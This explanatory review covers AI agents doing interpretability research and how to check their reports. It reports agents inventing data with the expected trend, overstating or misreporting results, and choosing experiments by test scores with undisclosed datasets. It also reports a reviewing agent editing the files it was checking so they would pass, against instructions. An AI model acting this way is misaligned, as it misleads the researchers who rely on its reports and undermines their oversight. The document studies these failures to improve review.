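1. It observed the MLP's outputs without changing anything. The outputs for "x" were far from those for other tokens (a distance of about 2.65), while the other tokens' outputs were almost identical to each other (0.04 to 0.07).
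2. It proposed that the MLP marks whether each token is "x".
3. It tested this by swapping the MLP's outputs between an "x" and another token. The swaps had 97% and 99% of the effect that a complete switch would have.

If an experiment contradicts a hypothesis, HyVE proposes another, up to three per component. It can use ready-made functions for patching and ablation or write its own code, with up to five attempts to run it at each stage. At the end, it describes each component, assigns it one of five roles, and describes the task the whole circuit performs.

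| Measure | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Qwen-3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components given the right role | 76% | 79% | 74% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Tasks identified correctly | 83% | 75% | 63% | 25% |
| Code that ran without an error | 80% | 93% | 52% | 62% |
| Soundness of planned tests (0 to 2) | 1.41 | 1.24 | 1.71 | 0.71 |

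The role scores are less impressive than they look, because guessing from the component type alone is often right. In this benchmark, an MLP can be a mapper (which transforms a value), a combiner (which merges several signals) or an indicator (which detects a property). An attention head can be an aggregator (which summarises several positions) or a router (which copies from one position to another). Labelling every MLP a mapper and every head an aggregator would be right for 104 of the 163 components, or 64%. Qwen scores barely higher than that, and the best agent scores 15 percentage points higher.

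The description scores are more informative. Two language models graded each description as wrong, partly right or right, and Khan and colleagues used the lower grade. On a sample, these grades agreed substantially with human judges' grades. Even the best agents scored under 0.6 on these very small circuits.

The agents formed hypotheses well but had trouble testing them. On a sample of 17 components, the three commercial models' hypotheses averaged 1.94 out of 2 for how closely they followed from the models' observations. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests, but nearly half its code failed, often because of mismatched array sizes or misused library functions. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its tests were more often indirect or incomplete. In one example from the benchmark, an agent proposed that a component detects spam by combining information from earlier words, but the test it planned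 did not check the role of earlier words.

Testing improved the results. When Khan and colleagues removed the validation stage, the share of tasks that Gemini identified fell from 83% to 69%, and Claude's fell from 75% to 65%. GPT-5.4's fell by only three percentage points, perhaps because so many of its tests had failed.

They then tried HyVE on a circuit in Llama-3-8B, a naturally trained model, that adds three numbers. It has ten components. Some move the numbers to the last position, and others look important but have little effect when removed. Human judges rated the descriptions:

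| Model running HyVE | Right | Partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini had written the best descriptions on the benchmark, by a small margin, but did by far the worst here. It often assumed that a component whose activations pointed to the right answer must also cause it. The components listed in InterpBench matter by design, so confusing correlation with cause has little effect on the score there. This may explain why Gemini did so much worse here, though ten components from one circuit are not much evidence. Claude's result is still impressive for a circuit with redundant parts, but people had already found the circuit before Claude was given it. In a separate evaluation on circuits from published papers, agents did no better than a one-shot pipeline.

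### Refining the description of a feature

The corresponding question for features is whether an agent that runs experiments writes better descriptions than a model that reads the strongest examples once. InterpAgent, which Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) presented in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, starts with such a one-shot description. It then writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, measures the activations, and revises the description to address its weakest results. After up to four revisions, it ranks all the versions by their average position on seven measures, including how well a language model can use the description to tell activating texts from others.

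At least one revised description ranked above the original for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. The researchers conclude that refinement consistently improves on one-shot labels.

The figures do not establish that. The original is compared with four revisions, so if all five were equally good, a revision would come first 80% of the time by chance. Gemini's figure is almost exactly 80%. Claude's revisions won on 50 of 60 features, when 48 wins would be expected by chance. GPT-4o mini's figure is well below 80%. That baseline may be a little harsh, because revisions of the same description resemble each other and so aren't four independent chances to win. If they were nearly identical, they would win only about half the time by chance. Comparing the original with only the last revision would avoid this problem.

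Individual cases are better evidence for the method. For one feature in Google's Gemma 2 2B, the one-shot description was about knowledge and troubleshooting in technology, but InterpAgent noticed that the texts were in informal French. For another feature, InterpAgent could not choose between code and technical scientific language, and reported that the feature probably had more than one meaning. One-shot pipelines do not usually give such warnings.

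InterpAgent can also look for features. A user supplies groups of prompts, such as prompts in Spanish and prompts in other languages, and ordinary statistical tests pick out features that activate much more on one group. A language model then screens the candidates, which for the Romance languages reduced their number from 2,453 to 18. In a separate example, strengthening a Spanish-related feature in the model under study changed its continuation of "Hello, my name is" from Michael at the University of Iowa to Carlos at the University of Costa Rica.

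One test used a small model trained with most of its weights at zero, which makes its neurons easier to interpret. Gao and colleagues had taken about a researcher-day to identify, by hand, four neurons in it that help to close quotation marks. InterpAgent found two of the four in under two minutes. But its prompts were already sorted into groups that included single-quoted and double-quoted strings, which gave it the distinction to look for. One of the neurons it missed responds to both kinds of quotation mark, so it could not stand out in a comparison between them.

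Refining a description costs little. With GPT-4o mini, it took about three minutes and cost 0.6 cents, compared with seven seconds and 0.02 cents for the one-shot version. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando estimate about 12 cents per feature with GPT-5.4. At that price, a dictionary of 131,072 features would cost around $16,000, so the main obstacle to refining every description is that nobody has shown it improves them.

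### Finding a feature for a concept

SAEScientist-Bench reverses the problem. The agent gets a concept, such as Portuguese text or job postings, and has to find the one feature that best represents it among 131,072 in an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, set 20 such tasks and ran ten agents three times on each. The agents wrote their own test texts, up to 64 at a time, and could see which features activated and how strongly. After they submitted a feature, the researchers compared it with a reference feature that experts had chosen, using three scores:

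- The rank score compares how strongly the two features activate relative to the rest of the dictionary. If r is the submitted feature's average position and e the expert's, the score is 100 × 2e / (r + e), so matching the expert gives 100.
- The selectivity score measures how well the feature separates texts with the concept from others, including near misses such as an English sentence about Portuguese. Perfect separation gives 100, and chance gives 0.
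- The steering score measures how much of the concept appears in the model's answers when the researchers add the feature's direction, beyond what appears with no steering or with a random direction.

| Agent | Overall | Rank | Selectivity | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reference | 85.6 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.8 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.4 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 |
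| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.0 | 73.5 | 92.0 | 29.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 62.9 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.6 | 70.3 | 90.9 | 26.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.6 | 69.5 | 86.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.3 | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.3 | 55.6 | 84.2 | 23.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.3 | 47.7 | 84.9 | 24.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.3 | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 |

The top three agents scored too closely to rank, given how much their scores varied between runs. All the agents were good at finding features that detect a concept, but much worse at finding features that steer the model to produce it. The highest steering score by an agent was 31.5, a little over half the expert's.

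Some of that gap comes from the rules. The agents could not steer the model during their search, so they had to predict a feature's effects from what activates it. Anthropic's work on similar-looking "green" features showed how unreliable this is. The experts also had an advantage because their features were chosen using the evaluation texts, which the agents never saw. The benchmark therefore shows that activations are a poor guide to steering, but not how well an agent would do if it could run its own steering experiments.

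The expert's features are not always the best ones either. For Portuguese, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a feature that separated the texts perfectly and scored 88.8 for steering, compared with 85 for the expert's. But this feature activates weakly. Its average position in the dictionary was about 643rd, compared with 13th for the expert's, so its rank score was 4. For property listings, two features that agents chose steered the model more than twice as strongly as the expert's, but 33% and 53% of the resulting answers were garbled.

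The agents' records show some careful work. Claude Opus 5 was looking for a feature for cats and found one that responded strongly to sentences about cats. It then tested the feature on "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter". The feature responded to these too, so the agent concluded that it detected the letters "cat" and rejected it.

On the Portuguese task, the same model designed a good comparison but ignored its result. It wrote matching passages in Portuguese, Spanish and English, then submitted a feature that responded more to the English (4.50) than to the Portuguese (3.81). Steering with the feature had no effect. GLM-5.2 made a similar mistake when it looked for a feature that responds to descriptions of medical symptoms. The feature it chose scored 70 on a patient's history that contained no symptoms, which GLM-5.2 dismissed as negligible in its report. When the researchers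 steered with that feature and asked the steered model to introduce itself, it said it was a 32-year-old man with high blood pressure and diabetes.

### Improving a sparse autoencoder overnight

David Chanin gave Claude Opus 4.6 a different kind of job, which was to build a better SAE. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, Chanin describes leaving it to work overnight on the synthetic model with 16,384 known features. The main score was F1, which combines precision (the share of a feature's activations that are correct) with recall (the share of its true occurrences that it catches):

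F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A feature with 90% precision and 86% recall, for example, has an F1 of 0.88. An F1 of 0.88 was also the best average any SAE design had reached on this model. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 0.97, and Chanin had not thought an SAE could match it.

A program repeatedly prompted Claude to follow a task file. Each time, Claude chose an idea, wrote the code, trained an SAE for about 20 minutes on one GPU and wrote a report. Chanin occasionally added ideas to the file or removed them. By morning F1 had reached 0.95, and within another day 0.97. The match between the SAE's directions and the true ones also improved, from 0.78 to 0.84, where 1 would be perfect.

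| Change to the SAE | Source of the idea |
|---|---|
| Start training with more active features per token and gradually reduce the number | An option in Chanin's code, which Claude tried unprompted |
| Stop the middle-sized nested dictionaries from influencing the smaller ones inside them | An option in Chanin's code, with a hint from Chanin |
| Correct the feature activations once before using them | Claude, adapting a paper from 2010 |
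| Give slightly more weight to badly reconstructed samples | Claude, adapting a paper on rare concepts |
| Sort features by how often they fire before nesting them | Chanin |

The correction step impressed Chanin most. An ordinary SAE calculates its feature activations in one pass, so overlapping features interfere. Suppose feature A has the direction (1, 0), B has (0.8, 0.6), and only A is present. The input is (1, 0), and the encoder gives A an activation of 1 and B an activation of 0.8. Rebuilding the input from both gives (1.64, 0.48), which overshoots by (0.64, 0.48). Claude's version passes this error back through the encoder and subtracts 0.3 times the result from the activations. A's activation falls by 19% to 0.81, while B's false activation falls by 30% to 0.56, so the SAE is more likely to drop B when it keeps only the strongest features.

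The method is a variant of LISTA, an algorithm Chanin had not heard of. Chanin suspects it would be obvious to an expert in the older field of dictionary learning, and a commenter said that interpretability researchers knew of such algorithms in 2024. Claude's contribution was therefore to connect two literatures and test the connection, which few people had the background or patience to do.

Claude was less reliable at judging its own experiments. In one round, a bug kept the code from testing the idea, but Claude confidently reported that the idea did not work. It found the mistake and repeated the experiment only after Chanin told it to check whether the code was running. This kind of error is easy to miss because researchers usually recheck a success but drop an idea that seems to have failed. Claude also kept building on the first things that worked and needed prompting to try anything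 very different.

It is still unclear whether the improvements help with real language models. Chanin tested them on SAEBench, but the results were noisy and inconsistent across measures. Testing one design change properly can cost over $1,000 in computing. So far, the correction step seems to break SAEs for language models at its original strength, and at lower strengths its effect is hard to tell from noise. Chanin is more confident about sorting features by frequency.

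A commenter objected more generally that some of the gain may be luck, because an agent keeps the best of many noisy scores. The commenter's own team had seen a large early improvement of this kind in an automated search for better probes. In another search, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the last improvement was a change of random seed.

The size of this effect depends on the noise. If 50 SAEs are equally good but random variation gives their F1 scores a standard deviation of 0.005, the best will typically score about 0.011 above the average. Chanin's gain was 0.09, so luck could explain most of it only if the noise were several times larger. More likely, Claude found changes that suit this particular synthetic model. Chanin suspects this too, and plans to use a set of models with different properties. Another commenter had run the same task with several Claude agents and reached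 0.989 with an entirely different method, which removes any active feature that doesn't help the reconstruction. Both methods may be real advances, but a high score on this model may also be easier to reach than it looked.

A partial remedy is to keep the data that guides the search separate from the data used for the final score. Lange and colleagues do this, then remove each change from the winning program to see whether it mattered. This guards against lucky scores, but testing on a second sample from the same synthetic model would not show whether a method works only on that model.

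### Which steps agents get wrong

In all these studies, people made many of the choices. Khan and colleagues supplied the circuit; Tan, He and colleagues supplied the concept; Marin-Llobet and Ferrando supplied the groups of prompts; and Chanin supplied the score. Within those limits, agents were good at proposing hypotheses and writing varied test cases. They also know a little about most subjects. Goodfire gives the example of a genomics model that treats the sequences TAA, TAG and TGA differently from others. A machine learning specialist might see nothing special in them, but an agent recognises the three signals that end a gene's protein-coding sequence.

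Agents often skip the causal test unless the setup requires one. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of their circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, running on the same Claude Sonnet 4.6 model as HyVE but without its prescribed stages. It intervened on the model in only 15 cases, relied on observation alone in 12, and in the other four worked out the task from the examples without loading the model. It still identified the tasks about 77% of the time, as often as HyVE did. A correct description of a circuit's task is therefore weak evidence that the agent studied the circuit.

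More testing doesn't necessarily lead to better choices either. On SAEScientist-Bench, Claude Sonnet 5 saw the expert's feature among its candidates but never tested it directly in 21 of 60 runs, compared with five for Claude Opus 5. Yet Sonnet submitted that feature in 24 runs and Opus in 25, because Opus tested it and then chose something else in 27. Their overall scores were almost the same. Some of Opus's alternatives may have been reasonable, but in the Portuguese case it ran the right test and drew the wrong conclusion.

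Agents seem to be weakest at interpreting results. Goodfire found that its agents were biased towards optimism. When an agent could not download a dataset, it might invent data with the expected trend. Agents described an F1 of 0.5 as a "meaningful signal", or reported the one input in a hundred that worked. They also accepted 100% accuracy when it came from a bug. Chanin's bug instead led Claude to conclude that a good idea might be bad, but Claude had likewise not checked that the experiment measured anything.

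Goodfire's remedy is to have another model criticise the work, and in one case GPT-5 found an error in Claude Sonnet 4's code. Like Tan, Goodfire finds that human checking is now the main bottleneck. But a backlog of unchecked experiments does less harm than one of unchecked software, because people can check an experiment before building on it.

Wang, Fang and colleagues built such criticism into Mechanist, which runs on Claude Opus 4.7 and has a library of 32 interpretability methods. A separate agent checks whether each conclusion holds when the method, data or model changes, and GPT-5.4 reviews the work independently. In one project, Mechanist studied prompts in which someone holds a false belief, such as James thinking that the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles when it is in New Jersey. Setting one attention head in the small model Pythia-1B to zero cut the model's accuracy on what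 the person believes from 86% to 34%. Setting three other heads to zero cut its accuracy on what is true from 78% to 21%, and raised its accuracy on what the person believes to 100%.

Mechanist calls these "belief heads". The large and opposite effects suggest that the heads do different jobs, but they don't show that the jobs concern beliefs. A model that had lost access to its stored knowledge and repeated the city in the prompt would also get James's belief right and the real location wrong. Prompts that mention the wrong city without attributing it to anyone would help distinguish between the two explanations. The agents found components that matter and proposed a plausible description of them. Both agents and people find it harder to choose the experiment that could prove such a description wrong.

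Newer models may do better at this. None of these studies used a model as recent as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Mythos 5.2, and on SAEScientist-Bench an agent's rank correlated strongly (0.8) with its rank on a general index of AI ability. But Claude Opus 5 scored only slightly higher overall than its predecessor, Opus 4.8 (65.4 against 62.6), and the difference was smaller than the variation between Opus 4.8's own runs.

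## Checking what an agent reports

Researchers usually test an interpretability agent by giving it a circuit that people have already explained and checking whether it reaches the same conclusions. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues did this with six published circuits in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (March 2026). Their agent did fairly well, but they found several reasons why this result proves less than it seems to.

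### Six circuits with published answers

| Task | Example | Model | Parts of the circuit | Published groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | the Mary and John prompt | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
| IOI | the same | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Greater-Than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 |
| Acronyms | turning "Chief Executive Officer" into CEO | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
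| Coloured objects | giving the colour of one object in a list | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Entity tracking | saying which object is in a given box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

The agent runs on Claude Opus 4.1. It receives the list of components and 20 prompts, and studies one component at a time. It has tools to patch activations, return a head's attention pattern, and list the tokens in a prompt with their positions. A fourth tool, the logit lens, applies the model's final conversion step to a component's output to show which words that output makes more likely. In each round the agent reads the latest results, writes several hypotheses to explain them, and requests more experiments, often on prompts of its own. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component, with 6,382 calls in total. Claude then sorted the components into groups by comparing their descriptions.

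In one run, the agent studied head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, which Wang and colleagues had labelled a name mover. The first results showed the head attending strongly to the person who receives the gift. To test whether the head responds only to verbs of giving or picks a name by its place in the sentence, the agent tried "Sarah talked to", reversed the names and added a third person. It concluded that the head finds the person who is not acting and promotes that person's name. According to Wang and colleagues, the S-inhibition heads determine which name to choose, and the name mover copies it. The agent probably attributed both steps to the name mover because it studied each head alone.

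To score such descriptions, Haklay and colleagues had a second model, GPT-5, match each to one of the published descriptions for the same circuit. This is sometimes easy. In the Greater-Than circuit, one published group contains all the MLPs and the other all the heads, so GPT-5 could match a description correctly from the component type alone.

They also ran a one-shot pipeline, which gave Claude the tools' results on ten prompts, including patches from ten randomly chosen prompts. It did about as well as the agent. Either the agent's experiments added little, or, as Haklay and colleagues lean towards believing, the scoring could not detect what they added. For example, the agent tested whether IOI heads also work for companies, as in "The company sent a proposal to". Including the answer makes a description more informative, but earns no extra credit when the description is scored against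 a published label. Still, the agent made more than 6,000 tool calls without bringing its descriptions measurably closer to what people had written. Claude Opus 4.1 is over a year old, and newer models may open a gap between the agent and the pipeline, though they have probably also read more about these circuits.

### Why a match is weak evidence

Some of the published answers are doubtful. An earlier study had labelled head 6 in layer 2 of Pythia-160M a previous-token head. The agent's experiments did not consistently support this label, so Haklay and colleagues ran the head on 150 ordinary texts. The head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. That is still far more than chance would produce in a text of any length, and the original label concerned IOI sentences, where the head may be more regular. But an agent that called the head irregular would have lost a point for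 a defensible answer.

This problem is bigger for the entity-tracking circuit, whose published account puts 40 heads in one group called value fetchers. These heads are supposed to attend to the object in the right box and copy it to the output. Over 500 examples, one head attended most to the right object 90% of the time, another did so 2% of the time, and 28 of the 40 did so less than half the time. Some heads more often attended most to a wrong object from the same prompt. The shared label may be a fair summary of what the group does together, but it is a poor standard for checking descriptions of individual heads.

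An agent may also be remembering a published result rather than finding it. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude, without tools or web access, what it knew about the IOI circuit. It correctly listed the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads and the four induction heads by layer and number. Its only visible mistakes were two extra heads in the duplicate-token class. GPT-5, the judge, also remembered the circuit, though less accurately. The agent's work had not made this obvious, because it never mentioned recognising the task, mostly avoided the published terms, and gave imperfect answers.

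Claude did not recall the entity-tracking circuit and said so, but it guessed that early heads would link each object to its box, middle heads would carry this information forward, and late heads would look up the box in the question and copy the object. The published study found broadly the same thing. Researchers have described only a few kinds of mechanism in small models, so an agent that knows the literature can guess well without running any experiments.

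### Adding noise to the evidence

To see whether the agent was using its experiments at all, Haklay and colleagues spoiled them by degrees. They shuffled each result at random, for example by giving each word's probability to some other word, and mixed the shuffled version with the real one:

noisy result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

At α = 0 the agent gets the true results, and at α = 1 it gets nonsense. The accuracy of both the agent and the one-shot pipeline on IOI fell sharply once α passed 0.7. Answers from memory should have stayed about as good throughout, so both depended largely on the evidence.

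Below that level accuracy hardly changed. This is harder to interpret, because it might be a sign of memory, but the real pattern may also survive a good deal of noise. In an invented example, a head's true output gives the right name a probability of 0.9, and the shuffle moves that 0.9 to "table". At α = 0.6 the name keeps about 0.36 and "table" gets about 0.54. One such result is misleading, but over ten prompts a different random word would come first each time and the right name would keep coming second, so a careful reader could still work out what the head does.

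The experiment therefore rules out pure recitation, but it can't show how much the agent's memory helped it interpret good evidence. A sharper test would give the agent another head's results under this head's number. Whether the description matched the substituted results or the head that really has that number would show whether it came from the evidence or from memory.

### Scoring groups by swapping heads

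Haklay and colleagues also propose a score that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's predictions. They exchange the weights that decide where the heads attend (the query and key weights, or KQ), and separately those that decide what the heads move (the value and output weights, or OV). After each swap they compare the new next-token probabilities with the original ones, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is

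distance(h₁, h₂) = ½ × (√JSD after swapping KQ + √JSD after swapping OV)

A standard measure called the silhouette score then rates a grouping. For each head, let a be its average distance to the other heads in its group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. The head's score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the grouping's score is the average over all heads. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.3, s is 0.33. Scores near 1 mean tight, well-separated groups, and negative scores mean that heads tend to be closer to some other group than to their own.

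| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | Agent, best run | One-shot, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

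The published groupings scored better than random ones on every circuit, and the agent's usually scored between the two. On four of the five circuits, groupings that scored better also tended to agree more with the published ones (rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.74). On the fifth, IOI in Pythia, the correlation was about zero.

This is encouraging for a score that uses no human judgement, but even the published groups reach at most 0.21, and those for coloured objects barely cluster. The agent's best grouping for acronyms scores higher than the published one, which could mean that it is better, or that one of fifteen groupings of eight heads scored well by chance. Backup heads can distort swaps as they do ablation, because a head whose function others can take over may seem close to every other head. The score also measures only the grouping, so an agent could group the heads correctly and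 describe them all wrongly. Haklay and colleagues call the score a proof of concept and suggest using it to choose between runs of the same agent.

### Reviewing the work behind the answer

Bai and colleagues took a different approach in February 2026 with MechEvalAgent, a tool that reviews the whole project: the plan, the code, the data, a walkthrough of the code and the final report. They tested it on 30 interpretability projects. In ten, an agent had tried to replicate a known result, such as the IOI circuit. In another ten, an agent had studied an open question, such as how a model detects sarcasm or why it struggles to write an exact number of words. The last ten were code repositories from human research.

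MechEvalAgent, which is built on Claude Code, works through a checklist of yes-or-no questions in three areas:

- Coherence: do the conclusions match the recorded results, did the code carry out the plan, is the effect large enough to matter, and does the report give error bars or a statistical test?
- Reproducibility: does the code run and compute what it should? A fresh session of the same model then repeats the experiment without access to the report, and a separate agent checks whether the numbers agree to within 5%.
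- Generalisation: does the finding hold for at least one example on another model and one on new data, and does any new method work on a similar task?

They ran every review three times and counted a check as passed only if it passed each time. By this strict rule, over 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check and 80% failed at least one coherence check. These figures overstate the problem, because many of the failures were blocks of code that crashed and that the agent repaired in the next block. Human projects passed 78.9% of the checks, and agent projects passed about 75%. The clearest difference was in statistics, where 60% of the human projects reported a measure of uncertainty and none of the 20 agent projects did. Only human projects failed on generalisation, partly because their demonstration code was often tied to one kind of model. The generalisation checks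 were also easy to pass, since they required only one working example.

In one failure, an agent replicating the acronym circuit reported a correlation of 0.66 as its measure of how well the circuit worked. The permitted range was about 0.63 to 0.69, but the repeat run gave 0.72, and the other two reviews also found a gap of more than 8%. The gap arose because one line of the agent's code calculated the correlation on only the first 20 examples. The agent did not mention this in its report, and MechEvalAgent had followed the written instructions and used the full dataset. The human judge of this project noticed nothing wrong.

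The true figure, 0.72, was better than the reported 0.66, so the agent had not overstated its result. The gap alone would not be alarming. If the 0.66 is an ordinary correlation over 20 examples, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.31 to 0.85, which includes 0.72. But the repeat run showed that the reported number came from a different experiment from the one described in the report. An error bar would have shown readers how imprecise an estimate from 20 examples is.

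Other failures were more serious. An agent replicating the IOI work wrote that the results strongly supported its hypothesis, even though its circuit's score was −4.2% of the full model's, so the circuit slightly favored the wrong name. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published conclusion. In a project on unanswerable questions, the agent called its supposed circuit important, even though removing it had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components.

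### How good is the reviewer?

People reviewing the same projects with the same checklist found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of them and raised 51 more. If all 138 are real, it found 86% of them and the people found 63%. The 20 that only people found tended to need a wider view. In one, an agent had reported that a neuron had an effect of +0.13 across a multilingual task, but the figure came from the translation part alone.

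The 51 extra problems may not all be real. The human judges were three of the study's authors, with only one per project, and the same three then rated their own tool's reviews at over 4.7 out of 5. Some of the extra problems also come from different readings of the checklist. The tool and the judges agreed only 30 to 40% of the time on whether a block of code was redundant, because the tool flagged copied code and the judges did not. But several of the other problems, such as the 20 examples in the acronym project, are facts about the code that anyone can check.

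The tool's verdicts agreed with the judges' more than 80% of the time. Bai and colleagues also tried a version that read only the report and another that could read the code but not run it. For these, agreement fell to about 45% on average, which is no better than chance. Both versions mostly erred by failing work that the judges had passed. Part of this drop was to be expected, because the judges had run the code and the restricted versions had to guess what running it would show. Even so, an AI reviewer that only reads papers is of little use for this purpose.

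The human reviews took 2.2 hours on average: 1 hour for a replication, 2.3 for an open question and 3.35 for a human repository. MechEvalAgent usually needed less than half an hour for an agent's project and about an hour for a person's. In early runs, however, it sometimes edited the files it was reviewing to make them pass, despite instructions not to, and the researchers had to restrict its access. It also tended to pass unclear cases, and sometimes altered code it was supposed to rerun unchanged.

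Another model might also have reached different verdicts. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) regraded 30 agent-written papers from a benchmark of open problems in physics, chemistry and related fields. They kept the benchmark's own instructions but used a judge from a different developer, which passed twice as many papers as the official judge. A pass rate from one AI reviewer is therefore hard to interpret by itself.

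### A procedure for reviewers

Suppose an agent reports that a particular attention head in an open model detects sarcasm, and there is no published answer to check this against. A reviewer can still learn a lot about whether the claim is true in five steps, the first of which comes before the agent starts.

**1. Testing the agent on fresh tasks** catches memory and informed guessing. Khan and colleagues left the two IOI models out of their benchmark for this reason. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) went further by using the central questions of two unpublished papers. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. The unpublished papers' authors graded the agents' papers and clearly rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled all the engineering, but they had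 tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and then presented the weak negative results as findings. Few people know a question well enough to make that judgement, and those who do may be biased. These graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way.

**2. The reviewer tests the claim on held-out data.** They write new sarcastic and sincere sentences, use the agent's description to predict how the head will respond, and only then run the model on them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also values explanations for letting people predict behaviour on new cases. This test catches both cherry-picked results and descriptions that fit only the agent's own examples.

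Agents do select experiments by their test scores. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, gave an automated research system, The AI Scientist v2, five candidate experiments to choose from. When they reversed the test scores and left the training and validation scores alone, it picked the candidate with the worst training and validation scores 49% of the time. Before the reversal, it never picked that candidate. Asking the agent to register its prediction in advance is not enough, because it could have run the experiment first. A released model is always available to query, as *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out. The reviewer therefore has to keep the test sentences away from the agent. A person also has to think of what else the head might detect, such as exaggeration or complaint, and include sentences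 that distinguish these from sarcasm. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) argues that this kind of challenge matters more as agents make plausible positive results easy to produce.

**3. Rerunning and reading the code.** Rerunning the code catches reported numbers that it does not produce, but misses cases where it produces the right numbers by a different method from the one reported. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, audited 96 machine-learning projects carried out by agents. Rerunning the code reproduced the reported numbers in 33 projects, but in eight of those the code did not match the report's description of it. Reading the code against the report's claims caught seven of the eight.

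The reviewer should also trace each number to the run that produced it. In a sample of 256 numerical claims, Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that about four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to another experiment, measure or run. A simple search for the number would have accepted 87 to 95% of these. Failing to confirm a result does not necessarily mean it is wrong. In one project that Shen and colleagues audited, a file that should have held the model's weights was a web page, so they recorded the result as blocked rather than wrong. Even after a perfect rerun, a person has to judge, for instance, whether removing the head should affect sarcasm if the model has a backup.

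**4. Known answers can be planted.** Researchers can measure an agent's error rate by mixing questions with known answers in with the real ones. These can involve small models with known circuits, like those Khan and colleagues used to test HyVE, or cases where there is nothing to find. Researchers can also limit the score an honest method should reach. Luo and colleagues secretly changed 20 or 30% of the labels in a test set, so an honest method should score no more than about 80 or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported more than 97% in four of 20 runs. It had used a smaller dataset or made up its own, and did not always disclose this in its papers. It had not looked at the test answers.

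Good results on planted cases carry over only if those cases resemble the real one. Someone has to judge whether a two-component circuit in a toy model is anything like how a large model handles sarcasm. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tests explanations of models' behaviour on questions with checkable answers, notes the same limit in its own test. It treats failure as more informative than success, because a tool that can't find an easy cause is unlikely to find a hidden one.

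**5. It helps to ask for a record of everything that failed.** The record shows how many heads, prompts and measures the agent tried before it found its result. The more it tried, the less surprising the result is. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for four kinds of methodological fault in agents' projects. The model was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper and 74% when it also had the logs and code. Such records are often missing. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) surveys these systems and finds that 83% release their code but only 38% release random seeds and run logs.

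Tan and colleagues found on SAEScientist-Bench that success depended less on how much an agent explored than on whether it tested its ideas with informative counterexamples, so a long record is not in itself a good sign. The agent's own summary can't replace the record, because the agents in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) regularly reported success after experiments that had clearly failed. But the record can also be misleading. The bug in Chanin's overnight run would have appeared in it as another idea that did not work, so a person still has to open some of the failed runs and check that the code tested the idea.
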